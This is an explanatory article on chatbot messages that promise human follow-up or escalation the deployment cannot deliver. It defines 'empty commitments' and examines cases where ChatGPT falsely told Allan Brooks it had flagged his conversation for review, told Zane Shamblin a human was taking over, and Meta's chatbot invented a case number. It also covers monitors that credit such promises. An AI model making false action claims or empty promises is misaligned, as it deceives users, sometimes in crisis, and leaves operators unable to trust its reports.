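# Chatbot Fallback Messages That Promise Follow-Up No One Will Carry Out

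## What is a fallback message, and when is its promise empty?

A fallback message is the reply a chatbot gives when it cannot or will not do what the user asked. The simplest ones ask the user to rephrase. Others promise that someone will be in touch, that the system will check, or that a specialist will review the case. If the company or public body that runs the chatbot has not arranged for a person or program to act, the promise is empty, and the user waits for a call or email that will not come.

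### The parts of a deployment

Chatbots are computer programs that imitate human conversation. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a review by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) of their use in banking, separates them by how they produce a reply. Rule-based chatbots follow a decision tree or look for keywords, then send a template that somebody wrote in advance. More complex ones use a language model, a program that has learned the patterns between words in a very large body of text and predicts what comes next. A language model writes a new reply each time, although the result may read just like a template.

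The operator is the company or body that puts the chatbot in front of users, and is often not the firm that built the underlying model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes itself from the operators who build on them and from the end users. The operator chooses the chatbot's texts and tools and decides how many people work behind it. The deployment consists of the chatbot, its tools, its memory, its ability to run again later, and the people who work behind it.

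Chatbot software comes with stored fallback templates. In Dialogflow, Google's toolkit for building chatbots, the fallback is sent when the user's words match none of the requests the chatbot recognises. Google Cloud's *Default intents* gives a typical text: "I didn't get that. Can you say it again?" Microsoft's *Configure the system fallback topic* describes a longer sequence in Copilot Studio, a similar product. The chatbot asks the user to rephrase up to twice, then moves to a scripted section called "Escalate", which handles requests for a person. In Rasa, another chatbot framework, the last step can be a handoff to a person. Unless the operator sets that up, the chatbot sends one more stored reply and resets the conversation to its state before the failed exchange.

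A turn is everything the chatbot does between receiving a user's message and returning control to the user. During a turn, a language model can do more than write text if the operator has given it tools, such as a calendar or a ticket system. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request, known as a tool call, which other software carries out before returning the result to the conversation. A model can write "I have opened a ticket for you" whether or not it has made a tool call. Once the turn ends, a chatbot without a scheduler does not run again until the user writes.

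Tickets and callback requests usually reach staff through a queue. According to AWS's *Set up a flow to manage contacts in a queue*, a guide to Amazon's contact-centre software, a contact stays in the queue until a member of staff takes it or the operator's routing rules handle it another way.

### Refusals, deferrals and escalation messages

Fallback messages differ in what they lead the user to expect.

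| Kind of message | Everyday sentence | Follow-up implied? | Verification implied? | Human review implied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't help with that." | No | No | No |
| Deferral | "I'll check and get back to you." | Yes | Yes | No |
| Escalation message | "I'm passing this to our team for review." | Usually | Usually | Yes |

A refusal closes the matter, at least in that chat, while a deferral moves it to a later time, another channel or another person. Not every deferral contains a promise. For example, "Please ring our office on Monday" commits the operator to little more than answering the phone.

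An escalation message tells the user that the chatbot is referring the case to a human. Escalation is the actual handoff, and in Microsoft's *Topic escalation analysis* the term covers both live transfers and slower arrangements such as a ticket or a scheduled callback. A chatbot can send the message without escalating the case. In Copilot Studio, according to Microsoft, the Escalate section by default only shows the user a short text, and the operator must add the step that transfers the conversation. Chatbots created from Microsoft's customer service product include that step from the start.

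Messages about checking are often vaguer. In *Copilot Studio “SystemError”*, a post on a Microsoft support forum, Kumar (2026) reported a chatbot that replied, "Sorry, something unexpected happened. We're looking into it." The second sentence implies an investigation, and "we" suggests that people are conducting it. Microsoft's only advice for the same error code is to contact customer support. That leaves the next step to the customer, though it does not rule out an investigation by Microsoft.

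### The definition of an empty commitment

The most exact account of when such a promise has nothing behind it comes from Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*. They start from an older formalism in research on software agents, which writes a commitment as six parts:

c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩

Debtor x owes creditor y action α once condition φ holds, within time window δ, unless ρ releases the debtor. "Owes" is a formal term here and doesn't imply a legal debt.

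In the promise "A colleague will call you back today," the chatbot is the debtor because it made the promise, and the user is the creditor. The action is a phone call from a colleague, and the window closes at the end of the day. The user might release the chatbot from the promise by sending a message that the problem has gone away. The trigger here is a time, but the same analysis works for promises that depend on an outside event ("when your refund clears"), a later conversation ("next time we chat"), or nothing more definite than "later".

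The other half of the definition describes the deployment. Tang and colleagues list the chatbot's tools and what they do, and add four properties:

- whether the chatbot can act after the turn ends;
- whether it can schedule future actions or set triggers for events;
- whether it keeps a memory from one conversation to the next;
- whether it can create obligations for other people.

A promise is feasible if these tools and properties provide at least one way for the promised action to happen within the time window when the condition is met. Otherwise, the promise is an empty commitment.

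An empty commitment is already empty when the chatbot makes it, and an observer can establish this from the reply and the deployment's configuration. With a broken promise, the chatbot could have arranged the call but failed to, and an observer has to wait until the evening to find out. An empty commitment stays empty even if a colleague happens to ring the user that afternoon about an unpaid bill, since the chatbot's promise played no part in that call. Tang and colleagues applied the test to language models, but it fits stored templates even better, because the operator knows both the text and the configuration before the first user arrives and can check every template in advance.

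The definition also leaves out intention, which matters for whether an empty promise is a deceptive one but not for whether anyone will call.

### Three reasons why no path exists

Small changes to the callback sentence produce each of the failures that Tang and colleagues distinguish.

"I'll call you back today" is a capability failure if the chatbot has no telephone tool, because nothing in the deployment can make the call. The same is true of "I'll email you the summary" without an email tool, and of "I'll remember that next time" without memory that lasts beyond the conversation.

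The promise "I'll message you here at four o'clock" is a temporal failure in a deployment with no scheduler, because the chatbot can write messages but will not be running at four.

"A colleague will call you back today" is an agentive failure if the chatbot has no means of passing work to staff. The colleague may be able to call, but nothing links them to the promise. Tang and colleagues take this idea from the earlier theory of commitments, in which one agent cannot directly commit another. Similarly, a receptionist can promise that an engineer will come on Tuesday only because the receptionist can write in the engineer's diary. Customer service chatbots are especially prone to this failure because they speak for an organisation.

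A promise can fail in more than one way at once. If a chatbot has neither an email tool nor a scheduler, "I'll email you the summary tomorrow" is both a capability and a temporal failure. Tang and colleagues record every type that applies and report the highest-ranked one as primary, in the order capability, agentive, temporal. The types are useful to an operator because each corresponds to a different missing part. For example, a scheduler would let the chatbot send its four o'clock message but would not make a colleague pick up the phone.

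### False action claims and unanchored promises

Some replies report the action as already done. "I've booked you a callback for today" is a false action claim if no tool call in that turn booked anything. Tang and colleagues judge such claims separately from promises because they are about the past, but the two can be worded similarly. They instruct the language model that labels replies to treat "I've noted your request and will pass it on" as a promise and "I've passed your request on to the team" as a claim, though both would probably reassure a user equally.

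A promise can also be feasible but go unkept. For example, a chatbot may have a tool for creating tickets that staff act on, but write "A colleague will call you back today" without ever using it. This promise is not empty, because the chatbot could have arranged the call. Tang and colleagues describe such a promise as unanchored. To anchor it, the chatbot must use a suitable tool in the same turn. If a person needs to act, the tool should create a ticket or escalate the case. If the chatbot needs to act later, it should use a scheduler or reminder, and if it needs to recall something in another conversation, it should use a memory tool.

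People also make promises without arranging for anyone to keep them. The CFPB quotes a bank customer who dealt with two chat agents, both of whom may well have been human. The first told the customer to expect an open dispute and a provisional credit within 48 hours. The following week, the customer found no dispute on the account. The second agent confirmed that the first had never opened one and promised to get it done, but could not supply a case number.

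The test for anchoring is loose. Tang and colleagues check only whether the turn calls one of the right tools, not whether the contents of that call match the promise. A ticket asking the billing team to look at a meter reading next month would count as anchoring a promise of a phone call today.

When a reply contains more than one of these faults, Tang and colleagues give it only the first label that applies, in this order: false action claim, empty commitment, unanchored promise. They label the opposite mistake "over-refusal", as when a chatbot with a working ticket tool says "I'm afraid I can't arrange a callback". Without the tool, the same sentence is correct, and they call it a "deferral", a term they reserve for replies that decline what the deployment cannot do or tell the user how to get it elsewhere. "Honest deferral" is a clearer name, because "I'll get back to you" also defers.

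### What does not count as a promise

Much of what chatbots write about the future is not a promise. "Feel free to ask anytime" is a polite closing, "I can set reminders" describes an ability, and "you could set an alarm on your phone" is a suggestion. A chatbot also makes no promise of its own when it says what another system will do ("if you turn on notifications, the app will remind you") or drafts a letter in which the user promises something.

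Offers and promises that wait for the user's next message are harder to classify. "Once you send me your account number, I'll look up the charge" promises a later action, but the user's message makes the chatbot run again, so it will have a chance to act. Tang and colleagues count these replies separately and leave them out of their main failure rates. "Would you like me to ask a colleague to call you?" belongs in the same group, even in a deployment where the chatbot has no way to ask a colleague. The chatbot makes an empty promise only if the user says yes and it then promises the call.

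When a tool call follows "Let me check that" in the same turn, the chatbot is describing work in progress, not making a promise. The phrase is harder to classify when the turn ends there, because the user expects a result but no check is under way. The labelling instructions exclude steps that the chatbot meant to take within the turn, so a checker that follows them may not flag the reply. "We're looking into it" has a similar problem, because it is neither a promise about the future nor a claim that something is finished. Both are common fallback wordings, so counts based on this definition may miss some replies that leave a user waiting.

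### One sentence in four deployments

The callback sentence can now stand unchanged while the deployment around it varies.

| Deployment | What follows "A colleague will call you back today" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | No member of staff learns of the request | Empty commitment, agentive type |
| Ticket tool present, chatbot does not call it | No member of staff learns of the request, though one call would have told them | Unanchored promise |
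| Ticket tool present, chatbot calls it, staff work through the queue | A colleague finds the ticket and can ring the user | Anchored promise |
| Ticket tool present, chatbot calls it, nobody reads the queue | The ticket waits | Abandoned handoff |

Tang and colleagues' worked examples cover the anchored case and one close to the toolless case, in which the chatbot has a few tools, such as a clock and a document search, but none that reaches a person. Their method does not check what happens after the tool call. The tools in their tests are simulated, and the ticket tool's specification assumes that the human team acts on every ticket. This is a reasonable way to study a model's behaviour, since the model has no control over staffing, but a promise of follow-up would pass their check even if no one read the ticket queue.

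An abandoned handoff is a real ticket or transfer that no person then acts on. If nobody ever reads the queue, there is a good argument that the promise was empty from the start, because the staff are part of the deployment and none of them would ever have called. If staff normally clear the queue but overlook one ticket, the promise was an ordinary one that got broken. A reader can't tell these two cases apart from the transcript, or tell either from a callback that arrives on time, because all three transcripts contain the same promise and the same successful tool call.

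The callback queue can provide evidence of whether a promise is empty. AWS's *Manage cancelled callback to reduce agent handle time with Amazon Connect* notes that a requested callback stays in the queue until someone cancels it, a member of staff clears it, or the customer reaches a person. The software's transfer step checks whether the queue is full. According to AWS, the operator can add a separate check before the transfer to see whether anyone is on duty. In November 2025, AWS's *Amazon Connect launches monitoring of contacts queued for callback* announced a view of every waiting callback, with the customer's phone number and time in the queue. Operators can use it to find customers whose callbacks are about to miss their promised times and, if staff are available, send those customers to them first.

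## What has happened when chatbots promised help that was not coming?

It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript whether anyone was going to provide the help a chatbot promised. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 have some evidence from outside the conversation, though its strength varies greatly. OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT, its general-purpose chatbot, could not do what it told Allan Brooks it had done. Zane Shamblin's parents make a related allegation in a lawsuit against OpenAI. In Daniel Fisk Bennett's dispute with Facebook, almost all the evidence that the chatbot's claim was false comes from the chatbot itself.

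### Allan Brooks and the report to OpenAI

Over about three weeks in 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a small-business owner in Canada, that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next. Brooks had no history of mental illness. The conversation ran to more than a million words and 300 hours (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). After breaking free of the delusion with help from Google's Gemini chatbot, Brooks wanted OpenAI to fix ChatGPT's behaviour for other users, and he wrote to ChatGPT, "This needs to be reported to open ai immediately."

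Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI for four years, later studied the whole transcript. The blog post *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025) reprints long extracts from his analysis, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. ChatGPT told Brooks that it would immediately "escalate this conversation internally" so that OpenAI could review it, and that the conversation "will be logged, reviewed, and taken seriously".

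Brooks doubted this and asked whether it was true. ChatGPT insisted that it was. It wrote that his distressed language "automatically triggers a critical internal system-level moderation flag", a mark that brings a conversation to the attention of safety staff. It added that it had "triggered that manually as well". A few hours later Brooks typed "Status of self report". ChatGPT answered that it had sent several critical flags during the chat, which was now "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

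Within hours, ChatGPT went from making an empty promise to falsely claiming it had acted, and then to reporting progress on the action it had not taken. The promised review could not happen because ChatGPT had no way to pass work to OpenAI's staff. Brooks asked for confirmation and then checked back, as a careful user should, and each time ChatGPT gave him a more specific falsehood.

According to Adler, ChatGPT cannot trigger a human review. Citing the same analysis, Wilkins writes in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that ChatGPT also cannot access the system that flags problematic conversations to OpenAI.

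The supposed automatic flag differs slightly because a company's software can flag a conversation without the chatbot's involvement. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in the transcript, and that one fault the tools could detect was excessive validation of the user. He told Nolan that this signal "was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that, when such conversations began to spread, OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. Brooks's distress therefore probably did not trigger any automatic flag.

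Even Adler could not be sure of this from the transcript. He told Nolan that ChatGPT was "so convincing and so adamant" that he wondered whether OpenAI had added the function after he left. He asked the company, which confirmed that it had not, but few users could have gotten that answer. OpenAI's confirmation is the strongest evidence in these three cases because the company develops and operates ChatGPT, and so knows what the deployment can do.

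An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress. The spokesperson mentioned referrals to professional help, stronger safeguards on sensitive topics and encouragement to take breaks during long sessions. None of these changes deals with false claims of escalation, so a later version could still tell a user that it had filed a report when it had not.

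Brooks also used a real channel, writing to OpenAI's support team to "formally report a deeply troubling experience" and offering the full transcripts. After some back-and-forth with an automated screening message, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it stored about him. He replied that this was "a serious report of psychological harm" and asked for escalation to the trust and safety team or the legal team. The next message explained that chatbots can produce false statements and encouraged him to give bad answers a thumbs-down. ChatGPT could have truthfully told him to contact support, but judging by these replies, that might not have got him a review either.

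Adler mentions another distressed user, a man who died in April 2025. He had believed that he was sending messages to OpenAI's executives through ChatGPT, which could not pass them on. The extracts do not include ChatGPT's replies, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT had offered to deliver the messages or the man had assumed that it would.

### Zane Shamblin and the human who was taking over

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who had just finished a master's degree at Texas A&M University, died by suicide on 25 July 2025 after a conversation with ChatGPT that lasted more than four hours. His parents, Kirk and Alicia Shamblin, are suing OpenAI. Their *Amended Complaint* is the fullest account of what ChatGPT wrote to him, but it consists of allegations that OpenAI has yet to answer at trial. His parents mainly allege that ChatGPT deepened his isolation and encouraged his suicide. The promises of human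 help are a small part of the complaint.

Reporting outside the lawsuit supports some of the account. *You're not rushing. You're just ready*, a November 2025 CNN report by Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera, quotes the same message about a human taking over. The reporters read nearly 70 pages of the last conversation and excerpts from thousands of earlier pages.

That message first appeared in early July 2025, when Shamblin wrote to ChatGPT about not wanting to exist. He had not asked for a person, but ChatGPT replied, "i'm letting a human take over from here", described this human as "someone trained to support you through moments like this", and told him to "hang tight".

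Shamblin tested the offer by writing "mic check" and then "can you do that?" ChatGPT answered, "nah, man – i can't do that myself", and said the message "pops up automatically when stuff gets real heavy". His parents allege that ChatGPT then encouraged him to keep talking to it and did not direct him to actual help.

They allege that ChatGPT made the promise again about three weeks later, in Shamblin's last conversation. Near the end, he sent versions of the same farewell at least eight times. ChatGPT allegedly answered the first two with encouragement and the next five with a message promising a human. Only one of those five messages mentioned 988, the number of the US suicide and crisis line. Kuznia and colleagues also report that ChatGPT promised a human first and gave the number, which could have connected him to a person, only after he had repeated his farewell.

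According to the complaint, no human took over and ChatGPT notified nobody. CNN also reports that ChatGPT kept writing the replies after the promise. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI had any way for a person to join the conversation. The Shamblins' evidence that it did not is largely ChatGPT's own remark that it could not hand the conversation to a person. OpenAI's confirmation to Adler is relevant, but he had asked about reporting a conversation to the company, which would be a separate function from handing it to a trained supporter.

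This gap is more serious than a missed callback because a person in crisis who is told to "hang tight" and believes help is coming has less reason to look for it elsewhere. Nobody knows how Shamblin read the message on the last night. He had already asked about it once, and the answer gave him good reason to disbelieve it.

His parents learned of the exchanges only after his death. His roommate suggested looking at his ChatGPT history, and his mother reset the password on his account to read it.

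OpenAI told CNN that this was "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and that it was reviewing the filings. It said it had updated ChatGPT's default model in early October 2025 to recognise distress better and guide people towards real-world support. It had also expanded access to crisis lines and begun to redirect sensitive conversations to safer models. In its statement, OpenAI did not say whether a human could take over a conversation or explain where the message came from.

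Brooks has also sued OpenAI. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists both suits in a coordinated proceeding on ChatGPT product liability, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families there learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. Among other measures, the Shamblins want the court to require reports to a user's emergency contacts when the user expresses suicidal thoughts. This would give ChatGPT a way to reach a person, though that person would be a relative or friend rather than the trained supporter mentioned in the message.

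### Daniel Fisk Bennett and the case number

Daniel Fisk Bennett, a veteran and counsellor in Washington State whose YouTube channel has more than 100,000 subscribers, had begun to earn money from his videos on Facebook. To get paid, he needed to change the name on his Facebook page to his legal name. KIRO 7, a local television station, reported in 2026 that he had spent days messaging the customer service chatbot of Meta, Facebook's owner, without making progress. After dozens of messages, he pushed for a phone call or an email from a human.

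He also asked the chatbot whether it was doing anything or only saying so, and added, "I have a feeling I'm being lied to." The chatbot replied, "I'm actually escalating it", told him that he "should get a response soon from a human agent", and gave him a case number.

A case number is persuasive because it implies a record that staff can look up and gives the customer something to quote later. The bank customer in the CFPB's review had reason to worry because the second agent could not supply one.

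Fisk Bennett grew suspicious and asked the chatbot whether it had misled "the user" by claiming to have created a support ticket "just to satisfy that query." After a smiling emoji, it replied, "Yeah, kinda", and explained that it had made up the case number "to play along" and give him an answer. It then said it had not created a ticket and offered to try creating a real support request.

It is unknown whether the chatbot could create a ticket, or whether it did. If it had no ticket tool, the case number was a false action claim and the promise of a human response was empty too. If it had a tool but didn't use it, the case number was still false, though the chatbot could have created a real ticket. Its offer of a "real support request" suggests it had a working tool, but it might have invented that too. The ticket could even have existed and the confession been wrong, in which case Fisk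 Bennett's request was waiting in a queue.

Meta could settle the matter by searching for the case number. KIRO 7 asked the company for comment three times over ten days but had received no reply by its deadline.

The name change went through about a month after the trouble began, during his interview with KIRO 7, and he attributed it to the reporters' visit. The timing makes his explanation plausible, but the station does not report who made the change or why, and a slow queue could also explain it. He has filed a formal complaint with the state's attorney general.

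Natasha Jaques, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told KIRO 7 that the behaviour did not surprise her, because developers build chatbots to satisfy users and an invented ticket number can satisfy them. Her comment makes the confession more believable, but she was describing chatbots in general and offered no evidence about this ticket.

### Why a chatbot's confession settles little

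Both the Shamblins and Fisk Bennett rely on something the chatbot wrote later about its earlier message. When a person admits to a lie, the admission is credible because the person remembers what happened and usually has something to lose by admitting it. Neither is true of a chatbot, which generates an admission the same way it generated the promise, as text that fits the conversation so far.

The later answer may still be correct. Tool results return to the conversation, so the model may have a record of any call when the user asks. If there is no record, "I didn't actually create a ticket" could accurately describe the conversation. But the answer is not guaranteed to match the record, and users generally see only the answer.

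Asking a chatbot directly whether it has escalated a problem can produce another false answer. When Brooks asked ChatGPT whether its claim of escalation was true, it falsely assured him that it was. Fisk Bennett asked Meta's chatbot much the same question and at first got a similar assurance, but when he asked again, he got the opposite answer. At least one of those two answers must have been false, and KIRO 7's account of the conversation does not show which.

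The wording of Fisk Bennett's second question may have influenced the chatbot's confession. The question already included the claim that the chatbot had intentionally misled him to satisfy his request, and the chatbot agreed, repeating the motive in slightly different words. AI researchers call a model's tendency to go along with its user "sycophancy". Nolan reports that Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, identified it as a factor in Brooks's conversations. A sycophantic chatbot might well reassure a user who wants reassurance and then confess once he accuses it, and its confession would sound the same whether or not a ticket existed.

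Another weakness of ChatGPT's explanation to Shamblin is that it may be invented, even though "pops up automatically" sounds like a description of how the product works. The *Amended Complaint* adopts the explanation, calling the later messages a "broken pop-up message". But ChatGPT had described an automatic moderation flag to Brooks in even more technical language, and Adler calls those details "totally made up". The explanation is also less of an admission than it first seems, because ChatGPT wrote that it could not bring in a human "myself", which leaves open whether some other system would do so.

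Better evidence has to come from outside the chatbot's account of itself. OpenAI's confirmation to Adler is one example. A log of the tool calls in Fisk Bennett's conversation or a search of Meta's ticket system would be others. The transcript can also help when it records events as well as the chatbot's explanations. If ChatGPT kept answering Shamblin after announcing that a human was taking over, then no human had taken over, regardless of how ChatGPT explained it.

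### Which messages were templates?

Neither OpenAI nor Meta has publicly identified any of the messages in these cases as a stored template. The wording provides some clues.

| Message | Clues in the text | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to Brooks, on flags and human review | Answers each of his questions and adds new details as he presses | Almost certainly generated |
| ChatGPT to Shamblin, on a human taking over | Recurs weeks apart, but addresses him by name and mostly keeps to the chat's lower-case style | Unknown |
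| Meta's chatbot to Fisk Bennett, on escalation | Takes up the word "actually" from his question | Probably generated |
| OpenAI support to Brooks | Generic advice that does not fit his report | Possibly stored text |

In the last of these exchanges, Brooks suspected that the reply was a template and complained to OpenAI of a "canned personalization response". The support messages were unhelpful, but none that Adler quotes promises a review that could not happen. The false promises to Brooks came from the chatbot, which generated each reply instead of using a template.

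The message to Shamblin is the hardest to classify as either a template or generated text. The repetition and the abrupt change from the chatbot's slang to the language of a crisis service suggest a template. However, a language model can also repeat a phrase almost word for word, especially one it learned in training, and the lower-case "i'm letting a human take over" would be an odd way for a company to write a safety notice. According to the *Amended Complaint*, only one of the five messages on the last night mentioned 988, so they were not all identical. That could mean the model generated them or that there was more than one template.

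If the message was a template, someone at OpenAI wrote or approved the promise of a trained human and could have checked it beforehand. If the model generated the message, there was no text to check beforehand, and OpenAI would have had to find the behaviour by testing the model in conversations like Shamblin's.

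## Where do these messages come from?

A chatbot can send an empty promise because an operator stored the text in advance, because a safety filter swapped it in, or because a language model generated it. How operators test and measure their chatbots affects whether anyone notices the problem.

### Scripted chatbots

A scripted chatbot identifies what the user wants with a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. The classifier compares the user's message with example phrases for each kind of request the chatbot recognises and gives each kind a score. If the highest score reaches a set threshold, the chatbot follows the script for that kind of request. Otherwise it sends the stored fallback message.

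Suppose a water company's chatbot recognises three requests and has a threshold of 0.60. A customer writes, "The new meter has been counting double since you fitted it." The classifier gives 0.41 to "report a leak", 0.34 to "pay a bill" and 0.08 to "move house". Since all three scores are below 0.60, the chatbot sends its fallback: "I've passed this to our support team, who will contact you within two working days."

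The score measures only how closely a customer's message resembles the examples, not how urgent the problem is or whether a support team is waiting for the message. So a customer who types a joke gets the same promise as one who reports a burst water main in unfamiliar words.

With a threshold of 0.40, the customer would have received instructions for reporting a leak, which is the wrong answer but not a false promise. Raising the threshold prevents some wrong answers but causes more fallbacks. If the fallback message contains an empty promise, a cautious operator will therefore make that promise more often.

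Unusual complaints are the most likely to fall below the threshold, and some of them are important. The CFPB warns that a bank's chatbot may recognise a dispute only if the customer uses particular words or syntax. A customer who describes a wrong charge differently can get the default reply, even though the law requires banks to identify disputes accurately.

### Separate settings for the words and the handoff

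The water company's fallback message says that the chatbot has passed the user's message on, but writing that sentence does not make the chatbot forward anything. The same is true of text written in the Escalate section in Copilot Studio and in other products.

Google Cloud's *CX Agent Studio handoff*, a guide to a Google product for building customer service agents, describes a tool that ends a session. The tool has separate settings for the escalation message, the phone number that receives transferred calls, and whether the conversation goes to a human agent at all.

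A Dialogflow chatbot can signal that a live agent should take over a conversation. According to Google Cloud, Dialogflow uses this signal only to measure how many conversations went to a person, and anything further is up to the operator. If an operator wrote a message promising follow-up and set the signal but built nothing else, the user would be left waiting, and Dialogflow would still count the conversation as handed off.

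In smaller products, the gap can instead be between the chatbot's reply and the staff alert. According to the setup guide from GPT-trainer, a chatbot vendor, operators can write what the chatbot replies when a user asks for a person. Staff get an alert only if a separate switch is on and their browser and operating system allow notifications. If they miss it, they can still find the request by checking the inbox, where an orange dot marks it. The built-in preview cannot test escalation, so operators have to use a public link to check whether it works.

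GPT-trainer can also notify staff whenever the chatbot's reply contains a phrase the operator has chosen. The promise of follow-up can then trigger the notification itself, although it might not if the chatbot words the promise differently.

Because the settings are separate, a message that was true at launch can become false without anyone editing it. Suppose the water company's chatbot emailed each unrecognised message to a shared mailbox. The company later merges two teams and closes the mailbox, or it changes its ticket software and the old connection stops working. The colleague who closes the mailbox may not know that a chatbot depends on it. The chatbot keeps sending its fallback message, and this step succeeds every time because all it does is send text. Opening hours cause a milder version of the problem, since "Someone will be with you in a few minutes" may be accurate on Tuesday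 morning but false on Saturday night.

A promise of follow-up can go unkept even when the chatbot does alert a person. *Human Takeover* (Gem, 2026), a product announcement from the chatbot company Chat Thing, describes how the company's assistant used to handle questions it could not answer. It told the customer that it would get a human to follow up, emailed the operator's team and left the customer in a silent chat window. The email could easily sit forgotten in an inbox.

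Gem also says that almost every tool worked this way. This claim deserves less weight than Gem's admission about its own product, because Gem was launching a replacement at the time and offers no survey of competitors.

### Safety filters

Many language-model chatbots have a separate filter that checks the user's message before it reaches the model, or the model's draft before it reaches the user. If the filter flags something, other software can discard the draft and send a stored message instead.

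Filters sometimes block acceptable text and sometimes let through text that breaks the rules. In *SCOPE*, Mazza and Levi (2026) review the types of classifier that enforce an organisation's policies on chatbots. Small classifiers are fast and cheap, and can match much larger models on a single narrow rule, but they lose accuracy when a policy combines many conditions. Large language models handle such policies better, but they cost more and can classify the same input differently each time. Some users will therefore get the stored message when they shouldn't, which may surprise them in the middle of an ordinary conversation.

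The stored message has to suit everything the filter catches, so it tends to be vague, such as "A member of our team will review this conversation." The person who wrote it may not know which team that would be, and may work for a different company if the operator bought the model and filter as a package.

The model's next reply depends on which text the software keeps in the conversation's history. Suppose the user asks, "When will they review it?" If the history contains the stored message, the model will probably treat it as its own earlier reply and may invent a time. If it contains the discarded draft instead, the model has no record of the promise and may deny making it. The model has no information about a review in either case. The message promising Zane Shamblin a human could have come from such a filter, though its origin is unknown.

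Replacing the text may not undo what the model did earlier in the turn. If the model had already opened a ticket, the ticket may still exist, and the user will never hear about it.

### What language models learn, and what nobody tells them

A language model learns from text that people wrote, and people who work in customer service often write "I'll look into this and get back to you." Most of them could follow up because they had a phone, access to the company's systems and a shift the next day. The model learns to write the same sentence, but it may be deployed without any of the things that let those workers follow up.

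Imitation is a plausible cause of these messages, but the best available comparison does not show that imitating service staff makes them more common. Tang and colleagues gave the same requests for later action to four open-weight models, which anyone can download, under two prompts. One described a general assistant and the other a support agent for a utility company. When the models had only basic tools, such as a clock and a document search, 32.8% of the general assistant's replies contained an empty promise, an unanchored promise or a false action claim, compared with 18.3% of the support agent's. The support agent also had a tool for looking up accounts, so the role was not the only difference. The support prompt may also have made replies such as "Please ring this number" more likely, because people in service jobs write those too.

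The model also lacks information about its own situation. Operators normally give it a short description of its role and a list of tools with instructions for calling them, but Tang and colleagues observe that operators almost never tell it whether it will run again after the turn ends. A model could infer that it won't from the lack of a scheduler in the list, but it would have to notice that something is missing, while the user's request for a reminder is explicit in the conversation.

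When the models had no tools, telling them about these limits removed nearly half of the failures. Missing information is therefore part of the cause, but the remaining failures need another explanation.

Models may make these promises because their training included few requests to do something later. Tang and colleagues searched two large public collections of chatbot conversations for such requests and rejected every candidate on review. People mostly asked chatbots to write things. If developers train their models on similar conversations, the training data will contain few good answers to "Remind me tomorrow", and much of what the models learn about such requests will come from conversations between people.

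### Training on approval

After training a model on ordinary text, developers usually train it further on people's judgements of its replies. Raters compare two replies to the same message, and the training makes replies like the preferred one more likely. Developers often train a second model to predict the raters' choices and use it for most of the rating.

Suppose a customer asks to talk to a person, and the chatbot has no tool for creating tickets. It could admit this and give a phone number, or it could make up a ticket number and promise an answer within a day. A rater who sees only the text may well prefer the second reply, because it is friendlier and seems to have solved the problem.

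Natasha Jaques made the strongest version of this argument when she commented on the Fisk Bennett case for KIRO 7. She said that if a made-up ticket number tricks people into being satisfied, it is "a fully valid solution under the metric that it's optimizing for", which would mean the chatbot has not malfunctioned.

The argument depends on raters being unable to tell a real ticket number from a false one. If raters could search the ticket system, they would mark false numbers down, and training would then discourage them. Customers who rate a chat as it closes also do not yet know whether the promised follow-up will happen. They are disappointed days later, and any rating they give then will probably be for a different conversation.

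The study by Jaques's team that KIRO 7 mentions is about how AI affects human writing, not about invented ticket numbers. To test her argument directly, researchers could train one copy of a model on ratings from people who could check the tool log and another copy on ratings from people who could not, then count the false ticket numbers each copy produced.

Tang and colleagues found false action claims in replies from all four open-weight models they tested, but none in 5,860 replies from GPT-6.1 Sol, a commercial model from OpenAI. This suggests that training on approval does not make such claims inevitable, assuming that OpenAI used it for this model as developers usually do. The comparison can't show why the results differed, because the models varied in size and many other ways. The zero count also relies on GPT-6.1 Sol's judgments of its own replies.

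Jaques described current remedies as "ad hoc patches" on an unpredictable system and called the problem unsolved. The result for GPT-6.1 Sol suggests that developers can at least make false claims rare in short, single-request tests. Those tests are much easier than a conversation in which a frustrated customer keeps asking to speak to a person.

### Evaluations that read only the reply

Developers and operators can correct a false promise only if their tests detect it. Some tests count a chatbot's promise that a person will get in touch as a successful escalation, without checking whether the chatbot contacted anyone.

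Mazza and Levi built a system that turns a written policy into a program of small questions, which inexpensive language models answer. One of their four test tasks consists of 371 customer support conversations. The task is to determine whether the chatbot's last reply was correct under a policy that requires it to escalate when a user has raised the same unresolved problem at least three times. To escalate, the chatbot must give a reply that "connects the user with a human agent".

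The classifier receives only the transcript, so it cannot check the reply against a tool log or ticket queue. Mazza and Levi adapted the task from an earlier benchmark, DynaGuard, whose policy was even more literal, since the chatbot escalated by returning a fixed string of text.

One intermediate program that the system produced checks whether the last reply connects the user with a person. Its instructions count a reply that "informs the user that a human agent will contact them", but not one that gives the user a phone number or email address. An operator who used this program to monitor a real chatbot would therefore credit an empty promise of a callback as an escalation, but not an honest reply with a working phone number. The benchmark's own definition is less explicit, and Mazza and Levi would not necessarily recommend this program.

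The same problem appears in a sample conversation about a missing blender, which a language model wrote to challenge the program. The chatbot ends by saying that it has logged a report and that "we" will review the delivery records within three to five business days. The correct label for this reply is "True", meaning that the chatbot handled escalation properly, because the customer had not yet repeated the request often enough. The label does not depend on whether the report exists. That is reasonable for testing how well classifiers apply a policy, but it would be a poor way to test whether a chatbot is truthful.

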